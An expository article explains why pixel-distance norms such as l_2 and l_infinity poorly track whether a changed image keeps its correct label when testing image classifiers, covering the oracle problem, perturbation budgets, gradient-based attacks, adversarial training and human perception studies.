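# Why pixel distance is a poor measure of semantic similarity when testing neural networks

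## How pixel distance came to supply the answers in tests

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic, using numerical settings learned from pictures that people have labelled. To find where such a network goes wrong, engineers often take a labelled picture, change its pixels slightly and check whether the network still gives the same label. They measure the size of the change by computing a distance between the two pictures from their pixel values. If the distance is small enough, they assume that the correct label has stayed the same, without having a person look at the changed picture. This assumption is unreliable because pictures with similar pixel values often show different things.

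A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. The values form a vector, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the image has values. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) defines a classifier as a function from vectors of n real numbers to the labels 1 to k. In practice, the network computes a confidence for every label and outputs the label with the highest confidence.

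### The oracle problem

The simplest way to test a classifier is to run it on labelled images that its developers kept out of training and count the right answers. This measures accuracy on images from the same source as the training data, but it can't be used on images that nobody has labelled.

Software engineers call whatever supplies the correct answer for a test input a "test oracle". For a sorting program the oracle is trivial, since anyone can check whether the output is in order. For an image classifier it is usually human judgement. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that a program able to compute the correct label of any image would make the network itself unnecessary. Paying people to label every new test image costs too much. A tester who creates a new image therefore has no correct label to check the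 network's output against, which is known as the oracle problem.

When a test picture has no known answer, testers usually use the answer for a picture close to it that has one. To do this, they need a way to measure how close two pictures are.

### Norms, budgets and norm balls

Take an image of only three grey pixels, with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and an altered version, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The differences are 0, +0.3 and −0.4. An l_p norm turns such a list of differences into one number:

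- The l_0 norm counts the values that changed, here 2. (On colour images some authors, Serban and colleagues among them, count a pixel once however many of its three values differ.)
- The l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The l_infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.4.

The general formula raises the size of each difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the largest difference dominates the sum, so the result approaches the size of that difference.

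A tester then sets a budget, ε, which is the largest change the test allows. All images within the budget of a given image form its norm ball. The ball is round under l_2 and a box under l_infinity, where each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. The choice of norm matters even in the toy case. The altered image falls outside the ball with an l_infinity budget of 0.3, because one pixel moved by 0.4. With an l_2 budget of 0.5, it lies exactly on the edge and counts as a legitimate test.

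Three datasets recur in this research, and *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses all of them. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cars, birds and cats, with 3,072 values each. ImageNet's standard classification task has 1,000 classes and over a million training photographs. Networks commonly receive each photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

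The usual l_infinity budget on MNIST is 0.3, nearly a third of the way from black to white. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that attempts to train a well-known MNIST network to withstand larger budgets failed, and that the distortion at those sizes is plainly visible. The usual l_infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) includes attacks of that size in a study of how visible different changes are. For ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues give typical limits of 3 in l_2 and 16/255 in l_infinity.

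A change with an l_2 length of 3 can be spread evenly over all 150,528 values, moving each by about two steps out of 255, which hardly anyone would see. A change of the same length can also turn three black pixels completely white.

### From a small change to a verdict

Suppose a photograph is labeled "palace" and the network classifies it correctly. The tester alters the pixels, checks that the result is still within the allowed pixel distance of the original, and assumes, without anyone looking at it, that it still shows a palace. If the network now answers "castle", the tester records a failure because the assumed label is "palace".

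Dunn and colleagues formalise this reasoning, writing O(x) for the correct label of an image x. A perturbation function t takes a labelled image x and a parameter p and returns a new image, t(x, p). A similarity constraint d accepts or rejects each p, and by definition it may accept p only if O(t(x, p)) = O(x) for every image x. So if d accepts p and the network's answer on t(x, p) differs from O(x), the new image is a failing test.

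For pixel changes, t(x, p) is x + p, and d accepts p if its norm is at most ε. The deduction is sound, but it depends entirely on the definition of d, which requires that no accepted change alters the correct label of any image. A norm bound does not automatically meet this requirement. Someone has to choose ε by hand, small enough for changes to look negligible, and hope that the choice works for every image in the dataset. Where it does not, the test is invalid, and the tester may log a fault against a network that was right.

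The same scheme works for other ways of changing an image, such as adding artificial fog or adjusting the brightness, as long as someone knows how much fog they can add without changing the correct label. Pixel norms became the most common choice partly because using them doesn't require this kind of knowledge about the subject matter.

### Finding failures and training against them

A norm ball in 784 dimensions contains too many images to test them all, and random sampling is a poor way to find the ones that fool a network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), a network still classified 51% of MNIST digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

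To find such changes, testers follow gradients. During training, an algorithm computes how the network's error, or loss, would respond to a tiny change in each internal setting, and then moves the settings so that the loss falls. The same calculation can show how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. A tester holds the network fixed and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one step, the fast gradient sign method:

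x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL lists how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Every pixel moves by the maximum amount allowed, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

They argued that the method works because small effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the model's internal sum by ε·m·n. No pixel changes by more than ε, however large the image, but the effect on the output grows with n. With ε set to 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

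Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the norm ball, moves the image back to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of adversarial training, in which a network learns from worst-case changes within a budget. They wrote the aim as a problem with two levels:

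minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The network's settings are θ, the image and its label are x and y, and S is the set of allowed changes, here an l_infinity ball. The inner part searches for the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the network until even that change does little harm. Their best MNIST network kept above 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%.

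The label y in this formula does not depend on δ, so training pushes the network towards the original answer however the change alters the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues had acknowledged three years earlier that adversarial training replaces the human labeler with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". If the ball contains a picture whose correct label is different, the network learns to misclassify that picture.

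A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's answer is constant over a stated set of inputs, typically a norm ball. Goodfellow (2018) noted in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that every certified defence at the time was specific to one particular ball. A certificate also doesn't prove that the constant answer is correct for every input in the set.

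A generator is a network that turns a vector of numbers into an image, which makes it possible to change images without editing pixels one by one. The space of those vectors is called its latent space. In one common training method, a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real photographs, and both improve as they compete. Some generators also take a label as input, such as "palace", and produce a new image to match, so the correct answer for the test is already known. Moving through the latent space can shift or turn the object, and even a small move may change nearly every pixel. Dunn and colleagues used a generator to build tests far outside the usual norm balls.

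### Where the convention came from

People were deliberately fooling machine-learning systems well before testers relied on pixel distance. Serban and colleagues trace the work back to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Those changes did not have to be small, and an attacker might rewrite every character of a message.

The requirement began with Szegedy and colleagues. For a given image, they looked for the change r with the smallest l_2 length that made the network give a chosen wrong answer, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They set no budget and used the distance to show how small a change was enough. They considered this a defect because they assumed that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Elsewhere in the paper, they say more carefully that imperceptibly tiny changes do not "normally" alter the class. This version is hard to dispute, but it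 covers far fewer changes than later budgets allow.

Goodfellow and colleagues switched to l_infinity, which they justified by the limited precision of digital images. These often store 8 bits per value, so they discard any difference finer than 1/255 of the range. If no pixel changes by more than the camera or file format would have discarded, a classifier should not change its answer. This is a strong argument, but it only covers changes of up to about 1/255. Their own MNIST experiments allowed changes of 0.25, more than sixty times as large. They justified these in a footnote, on the grounds that MNIST digits are essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the altered ones without difficulty. The limit therefore already depended on a judgement about human readers, made once for the whole dataset, rather than on a fact about sensors.

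Mądry and colleagues said that they chose the set of allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity between images", and took the l_infinity ball as a natural version of it. They also said that richer notions of similarity were an important direction for future work. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow gave a different reason for using the norm ball. It extends labels from known images to unknown ones without asking people, which is slow and expensive. On that view, the ball's radius ε should be as large as it can be without changing the class, and it doesn't matter whether anyone notices the change. He called the resulting exercise a toy game for basic research.

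Software testers adopted the convention for practical reasons. Many of their tools borrow from fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of mutated inputs to make it fail. An ordinary program's failure can be detected when it crashes, but a classifier that mislabels an image keeps running. An earlier tool, DeepXplore, found errors by running several similar networks on the same image and looking for disagreement, so a tester needed more than one network. In *DLFuzz*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) used a distance instead of the extra networks. Their tool follows gradients to alter an image and reports an error if the network's answer changes. They reasoned that at least one of the two answers must then be wrong, so nobody has to label the images. This is true only if both images have the same correct label, and they relied on a small l_2 distance to guarantee that.

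The tool's developers looked at all 366 images it produced and found none whose identity had changed. The images came from a small random draw, 20 per network, and the judges had built the tool, but the check is still reasonable evidence that very small changes preserve an image's identity. An altered image had to stay under a distance of 0.02 to remain in the pool for further mutation. However, an image that fooled the network went into the results whatever its distance, and two of the MNIST networks show average distances of about 0.27 and 0.28.

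DeepHunter, a tool built by Xie and colleagues, uses a more elaborate rule. An alteration may change a small fraction of the pixels by any amount, but if it changes more pixels than that, no pixel value may change by more than a set share of the full range. Xie and colleagues say that an image that passes "is meaningful", and it keeps its label. The tool also shifts, scales, shears and rotates images. After these transformations, the pixels no longer correspond to those of the original, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison makes no sense. Xie and colleagues therefore exempted the transformations from the pixel rule. They allowed one per image, assumed that moderate settings made it harmless, and measured later changes from the transformed image.

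*Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists several later fuzzing tools, including DeepSmartFuzzer and DeepEvolution. The fast gradient sign method is still in use, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) presents it, including ε, for attacks on image datasets. Researchers now use other measures alongside norms. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, describes checking whether changes are visible with measures of image structure, distances computed from neural networks and sometimes human observers.

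In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. By their count, none of the 27 offered evidence that the norms match human perception well. About 20% assumed a good match, another 50% used the norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Sen and colleagues do not list the papers or explain how they chose them, and 20% of 27 is not a whole number, so the percentages are best treated as rough. The later version of their study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020), attributes the use of these measures largely to mathematical convenience.

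## What a distance would have to do to track meaning

Even a distance that matched human perception perfectly would not be quite what a tester needs. The tester has to know whether two pictures have the same correct answer. Pictures that look different often do, and pictures that look alike sometimes don't. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, point out that "similar" is an ambiguous word, since two images might count as similar because both contain blue or because nobody can tell them apart. In work on testing classifiers, it usually refers to one of three relations:

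- People cannot see any difference between the two pictures.
- People can see a difference, but the pictures look alike.
- The two pictures have the same correct answer.

### How the three relations come apart

Suppose one photograph shows a dog on the left of a lawn and another shows the same dog on the right. The photographs are obviously different, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison compares dog with grass in two places, but the correct label for both is "dog". The opposite can happen with handwritten digits, where two images can share most of their ink and look much alike but have different correct labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 of its 784 pixels change.

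If people supply the correct answers, a change they cannot see does not alter the answer. Requiring changes to be invisible is therefore safe, but this standard is narrow and rather vague. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for it. They also describe attackers who don't need their changes to be invisible. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match may crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers can see the change but don't mind, because the picture still shows the fight.

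Whether the correct answer stays the same also depends on the question. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who must keep a particular person recognisable from one who can use a picture of any cat. Replacing one cat with another preserves the answer for a program that names the kind of animal, but not for one that identifies lost pets. Moving the dog across the lawn changes the answer if the program has to report where the dog is. A distance calculated from the two pictures alone is the same whatever the question, so a fixed budget can't be right for all of these tasks.

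Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, defines a failure by the correct answer. An altered image exposes an error if its correct answer is the same as the original's but the model's answer is different, however much the pixels have changed. Borji takes the correct answer from experts or physical measurements rather than from the average person. Goodfellow similarly treats human labelers as only an approximation to the truth, though perhaps the best available, because people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. Borji's definition describes exactly what a tester wants to find, but someone has to supply the correct answer for the altered image, and testers adopted distances to avoid doing that.

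Researchers sometimes set out to study one of these relations and measure another. Sharif and colleagues wanted to know whether images altered within common distance budgets still look like the originals to people. They had different groups label the original and altered images, and compared how often each group chose the correct label. They list their use of labels as a limitation because two images can get the same label without looking alike, but it is an advantage for testers because a test relies on the label.

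### Two demands on a budget

For a test based on distance to work, the budget must be safe, meaning that every image within it has the same correct label as the original. Most changes that preserve the label should also fall within the budget, or the tests will have poor coverage. Sharif and colleagues likewise say that a small distance should be both sufficient and necessary for two images to look alike. Dunn and colleagues require only that their similarity constraint be safe, so a constraint that accepted only the unaltered image would satisfy their definition but never produce a new test.

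| Fault in the budget | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It includes an image whose correct answer has changed | Changes its answer to the new correct one | The tester marks a correct model wrong |
| It includes an image whose correct answer has changed | Keeps its old answer (an invariance error) | The tester marks a wrong model correct |
| It excludes an image whose correct answer is the same | Changes its answer (a sensitivity error) | The tester never finds the fault |

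The test results alone don't show any of these problems, because a false alarm looks like any other failure and an invariance error looks like a pass. Some altered images no longer show anything recognisable, and Tramèr and colleagues put these in a separate "garbage class". A test on such an image is invalid whatever the model outputs.

A larger perturbation budget covers more images but makes it less safe to assume that they all keep the original's correct label. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) divide a norm ball into images that keep that label and images that don't. On CIFAR-10, they consider l_infinity changes of 8/255 too small to see. At 16/255, some altered images look unchanged and others look partly like a different object. At 32/255, many attacks change the correct label.

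This mixture harms standard adversarial training. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81% to 65%. They attribute the drop to conflicting labels, such as when a frog is altered to look partly like a deer but is still labeled "frog". Conflicting labels may not explain the whole drop, because resisting larger changes is also harder in general.

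### Why a perfect distance is as hard as classification

With a better distance, a tester might not have to trade safety against coverage. Tramèr and colleagues define what such a distance would have to do. They call a distance d aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, every image x₁ with the same correct label and every image x₂ with a different one,

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂)

For a distance to track meaning around an image x, every image with the same label as x would have to be closer to x than any image with a different label. A tester could then choose a budget for x that includes every image with its label and excludes all others.

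If the distance is not aligned, then for at least one image x, some image x₁ with the same label is at least as far from x as some image x₂ with a different label. Any budget ε large enough to include x₁ then also includes x₂.

Cases where pixel norms fail are easy to find. In Goodfellow's example, a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9 are only 2.83 apart in l_2, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 without changing which digit it is. Goodfellow advises against l_2 for this reason. The l_infinity norm ranks these two changes correctly, giving 0.3 for the noise and 1.0 for the change from 4 to 9. But Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting most images by one pixel, which people barely notice, is a large change in any l_p norm.

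Tramèr and colleagues prove (Lemma 4) that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. They do this by showing how to build each from the other. For example, an aligned distance for handwritten digits could be used to build a digit classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

1. Collect one labelled image of each digit, ten in all.
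2. Take a new image x. The classifier doesn't know its correct label, but suppose that it is 7.
3. The 7 in the collection has the same correct label as x. The other nine images have different labels.
4. Because the distance is aligned, the 7 is closer to x than any of the other nine.
5. Give x the label of the closest image in the collection. This gives the right answer for a 7, and the same argument works for every other digit.

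This rule is a nearest-neighbour classifier. With an aligned distance, it would recognise every digit perfectly from ten labelled examples and no training. (To handle unrecognisable images as well, it would need an eleventh example to represent them.)

For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned, but it doesn't help with testing, because anyone who had the classifier could compare its answers directly with those of the network under test.

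Even a nearly aligned distance would yield a nearly perfect classifier, so settling for one doesn't avoid the difficulty. The nearest-neighbour rule can mislabel an image x only if one of the nine wrong digits is at least as close to x as the right one. If this happens for each wrong digit in at most one of every thousand randomly chosen cases, the rule mislabels at most 0.9% of images.

Existing classifiers already perform about this well on ordinary MNIST digits, but testers deliberately look for unusual images, where classifiers are less reliable. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes adversarial examples as still unsolved after a decade of work, and attributes them to a severe mismatch between machine and human perception. Learned perceptual distances, such as the one in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, are attempts to approximate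 human perception. Addepalli and colleagues give the difficulty of finding a distance that matches it as a reason to keep working with l_p norms.

### Whether testing needs an aligned distance

Alignment requires much more than most testers need. A photograph of a white poodle in snow would have to be closer to one of a black labrador at night than to one of a white cat in the same snow. A tester who alters the poodle photograph never compares it with the labrador photograph, and only needs to know how far it can change before it stops showing a dog.

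Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured how far pixel distance falls short of the full requirement. They call a dataset aligned if the smallest distance between images of different classes exceeds the largest distance between images of the same class. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are 0.211 apart in l_infinity, while the farthest with the same label are 1.0 apart, the maximum possible. The other four datasets they examined fail in the same way. They also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier that used l_infinity and the training images. It mislabelled 21% of MNIST test images and 82% of those in CIFAR-10, where guessing would mislabel 90%. (Their table heads these figures "accuracy", but their discussion treats them as error rates, which is the more plausible reading.)

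A more modest aim is a safe radius, a distance around each image within which the correct label stays the same. Images beyond the radius may have any label. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different recognisable label. A change smaller than ε*(x) cannot turn x into another class, although it might still make x unrecognisable.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) provides the best evidence that common budgets are safe. For each training image in four datasets, Yang and colleagues measured the l_infinity distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest such distance was 0.737 in MNIST and 0.212 in CIFAR-10, against budgets of 0.1 and 0.031 (about 8/255). After they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the other two datasets, the smallest distance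 was at least three times the budget in all four.

Norm balls around images with different labels therefore don't overlap, even at the more usual MNIST budget of 0.3, which requires a gap of 0.6 between the images. Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are this far apart, some classifier can give every image in each ball the label of the image at its centre. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) interprets their result as a minimal distance between real objects of different classes.

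However, the measurement covers only images already in the datasets, and an altered test image isn't one of them. If a 3 and an 8 are 0.737 apart, a picture changed gradually from one to the other stops being a 3 somewhere along the way, not necessarily halfway. Tramèr and colleagues altered some digits so that people read them as different digits, without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. Because the balls don't overlap, the assumed labels don't contradict one another, but they could still be wrong.

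The safe radius also varies between images. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with four points in a plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have one label, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have the other. The two points on the left are 0.2 apart, so a single radius for all four cannot exceed 0.1 without regions with different labels overlapping. The two on the right are 1.1 apart and could each have a radius of 0.55. They suggest giving each point a radius of up to half the distance to its nearest neighbour with a different label. They also construct a case where a fixed radius that is only slightly too large makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half the data.

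*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) describes an algorithm that estimates a separate radius for each image during training. The radii averaged about 11 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with the usual 8, but some were below 8. Neither method uses human judgments of where the correct label changes. Sharif and colleagues warn that without a sound automatic way to set a threshold for each image, a person may have to check every one, which would bring back the oracle problem.

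Even if a tester knew the exact safe radius of every image, the tests would still have poor coverage. In the earlier example of the dog on the lawn, painting grass over the dog changes the pixels where it stood. Moving the dog to an empty part of the lawn changes those pixels in the same way, and also changes the pixels where it now stands. In every l_p norm, moving the dog is therefore at least as large a change as removing it. A radius small enough to rule out removing the dog also rules out moving it, so a model that recognises dogs only on the left of a picture could pass every test made from photographs with the dog on the left.

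## What pixel norms count and what people notice

An l_p norm depends only on the sizes of the differences between two images, not the order of those differences, so it doesn't matter where the changed pixels are or whether they are next to one another. What those pixels showed doesn't affect the norm either, because subtracting one image from the other removes the original picture. People rely on all of this information when they look at a photograph.

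### What the formula leaves out

Take two photographs of the same size and shuffle the pixels of both in the same way, so that a pixel from the top left corner of each ends up at the same new place in both. Every value still has the same partner in the subtraction. The list of differences therefore contains the same numbers in another order, and every l_p norm gives the same distance as before. If P is the shuffle,

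‖P(x) − P(y)‖ₚ = ‖x − y‖ₚ

Two pictures of a cat have become two squares of coloured static, and they are exactly as far apart as the pictures were.

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list four assumptions that engineers make when they use any l_p measure to judge how faithful a copy is: that fidelity doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, on how the error relates to the original, or on whether a pixel became brighter or darker, and that all pixels are equally important. Wang and Bovik consider none of these even roughly true for images, and they demonstrate how each one fails.

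To show that the arrangement of errors matters, they added random noise to a photograph, then sorted the clean version's pixels by brightness and moved the noisy version's pixels in the same way. The noise looks much worse in the sorted pair, presumably because sorting produces smooth areas with no texture to hide it. To show that the direction of change matters, they added the same amount to every pixel of a photograph, which brightens it, and then added or subtracted that amount at random, which badly degrades it. They also added one error pattern to two photographs, and it was far less visible in the one it had been designed to resemble. Finally, they spread noise evenly over a portrait, where it looks severe on the face and almost disappears in patterned areas.

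The same omissions matter for images of the size that networks use. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1 here.

| Change | Values changed (l_0) | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 0.06 | 150,528 | 0.06 × √150,528 ≈ 23 | 0.06 |
| Turn 161 black pixels white | 483 | √483 ≈ 22 | 1 |
| Move black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel | 150,528 | √150,528 ≈ 388 | 1 |

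In l_2, the first two changes are almost the same size. The first makes the whole photograph slightly lighter. The second alters only 161 pixels, or 0.3% of the picture, and its effect depends on where they are. Scattered over a dark background, they look like dust. But a pedestrian in black on a snowy road might also cover 161 pixels, 7 wide and 23 tall, and turning those white removes the pedestrian. Both altered pictures are the same distance from their originals in every l_p norm.

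The l_infinity norm does separate the brightening from the other two changes. The brightening, at 0.06, is just inside the usual ImageNet limit of 16/255, and the others are far outside it. That limit rules out removing the pedestrian, but it also rules out the dust.

The striped image looks the same after the shift, apart from its edges. But the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the distance is the largest possible between two images of this size, the same as between an all-black image and an all-white one. Few photographs contain stripes that fine. With stripes ten pixels wide, only a tenth of the pixels change, but the l_2 distance is still about 123, more than five times the distance produced by the brightening.

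### Two digits and some noise

Goodfellow's example of a 4, a 9 and a noisy 4 comes from a table that also gives the closest pairs of different digits under other norms, including l_1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The table leaves out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.

| Pair of MNIST images | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, the closest in l_0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
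| 7 and 9, the closest in l_1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, the closest in l_2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, the closest in l_infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with random noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

An l_2 budget large enough to include the noisy 4 also includes a 9. The difference between a 4 and a 9 can be little more than a stroke that closes the top, which changes a few pixels a lot and leaves most of the others alone. Their distance of 2.83 is about √8, as if eight pixels had switched between black and white. Noise of up to 0.3 changes each pixel only slightly, with an average squared change of 0.03, but there are 784 pixels. The total is about 23.5, and its square root is 4.8. (The table describes the noise as clipped to the range from black to white, but these figures match the noise before clipping. Clipping would cancel roughly half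 of the changes and leave a distance of about 3.4, which is still more than 2.83.)

The l_infinity norm does better here because drawing or erasing a stroke changes some pixels most of the way between black and white. A limit of 0.3 per pixel rules out changes that large but lets every pixel change a little, so it allows the noise and excludes all the real digits with other labels.

However, uniform noise is a favourable case for l_infinity, and Goodfellow adds that l_0 and l_1 can do better in other examples. One such example is a 4 with a single white speck in the corner. Its distance from the clean 4 is 1 in all four norms. In l_infinity, that is more than the 0.76 between the closest 4 and 9, but in l_0, l_1 and l_2 it is far less than any change of digit in the table. A tester who switches to l_infinity to handle noise will therefore overestimate the change made by a speck.

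### Equal distances that look unequal

Engineers who compress or restore images usually report the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between pixel values. It is the squared l_2 distance divided by the number of values, so the two measures always rank images of the same size in the same order. Wang and Bovik altered a portrait of Einstein in several ways while keeping this error almost constant. Stretching the contrast, brightening the picture, adding random noise, compressing it heavily as a JPEG and blurring it all gave errors between 306 and 309, equivalent to moving every pixel by about 17.5 steps out of 255. The contrast-stretched and brightened versions are good pictures of Einstein, but the other three are obviously damaged.

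Small movements of the whole portrait produced much larger mean squared errors. Rotating it slightly gave 577 in one direction and 590 in the other, zooming out gave 694, and shifting it sideways gave about 870. Wang and Bovik see a negligible loss of quality in these versions, although all of them have larger errors than the blurred one.

The researchers picked these pictures by hand, and they had helped create a rival measure, structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. But they also produced examples automatically. A program started from a distorted image and changed it step by step to raise or lower its SSIM score while holding the mean squared error fixed. The resulting pictures differ enormously in quality, so the effect doesn't depend on hand-picking the distortions.

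Experiments with observers also show that the visibility of a distortion depends on the photograph. Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2024), in *RAID-Database*, showed 105 people altered versions of 24 photographs, two pairs at a time, and asked which pair differed more. They used more than 20,000 of these choices to calculate how strong each distortion looked. The same amount of noise was more visible in photographs with flat regions, and the same rotation was more visible in photographs with a clear horizon. Noise of a given strength has about the same l_2 length on any photograph of the same size, so a single l_2 budget can't mark the point at which people begin to see noise on every photograph.

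Changes to a photograph can have the same l_2 length but differ in how easy they are to see. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested this on six photographs in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. They used several models of vision to calculate which pattern of change should be easiest to see and which should be hardest. Then they varied the strength of each pattern until observers could pick out the altered photograph 75% of the time, and found that the strength needed differed between patterns. Simple models that adjust the response at each point to the brightness and contrast around it made the best predictions, which fits with noise being harder to see in textured areas.

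Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) measured this mismatch for shifts and rotations in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*. They used a database of rated distortions to estimate how much root-mean-square error (l_2 rescaled for image size) people typically fail to notice. Rotating an ImageNet photograph by 0.19 degrees produces that much error, but people did not reliably notice a rotation until about 3.6 degrees. A sideways shift of 0.036 degrees of the viewer's field of vision also produces it, while the human threshold was 0.23 degrees. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where a rotation of about 2 degrees produced that much error and the human threshold, measured on simple artificial images, was 3 degrees. None of the six measures they tested, which included SSIM and the learned perceptual distance LPIPS, matched people in every case.

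No formula could fit everyone's judgments of similarity if people disagreed with one another, so Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, checked how much people agree. They asked twenty people to pick the five images closest to an original from up to twenty altered versions. On average, a participant's selection differed from the group average by 0.73 of a choice, while the l_1 selection differed from it by 1.18. People therefore agreed with one another more than with l_1, though the gap is only about half a choice and the study used ten originals.

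### An experiment that tests every norm at once

Showing that l_2 fails does not rule out other values of p. Sen and colleagues designed an experiment that could reject every value of p at once. They recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each photograph is 299 by 299 pixels and has 268,203 values.

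The researchers altered each photograph in ten ways, which they call directions. A direction fixes which values change and in what proportion, and a separate number, the scale, sets how much they change. In eight of the directions, all the chosen values move by the same number of steps out of 255, with dark values increasing and bright ones decreasing. These directions change 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 values. Some affect only red and others all three colours, and the changed pixels form a central rectangle, scattered dots or a patch around the animal's eyes. The other two directions come from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which the researchers ran against the image classifier Inception V3.

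Participants began each trial with the unaltered photograph and pressed a key to strengthen the change one step at a time. They were told to stop as soon as the picture looked different. They could step back to see the original again, and could give up if they saw no difference after 128 steps in one of the eight designed directions. Four extra trials checked whether they were paying attention by showing a photograph that stayed the same for 19 steps and became very noisy at the twentieth. The researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four.

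If some l_p norm matches what people notice, there is a single distance at which changes to a given photograph become visible. All ten stopping points should then lie at that distance from the original. For a change that moves s values by a steps each, the distance is

(s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

If two directions change the same number of values, the factor s^(1/p) is the same for both, whatever p is. Their distances are then equal only if their scales are equal, so people should stop at the same scale a in both directions. The researchers could check this without knowing p or the distance at which changes become visible.

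On the cat, they compared 288 scattered red values with 288 red values around the eyes. The median participant stopped at 62 steps for the scattered dots but at 37 for the eyes. If there were no real difference between the two directions, a gap this large would occur about once in 100,000 experiments (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶; this p is unrelated to the p in l_p). No l_p norm can account for the result, because none depends on whether a changed pixel belongs to an eye. Borji notes that pixels on edges and in other regions that attract attention matter more to people than other pixels.

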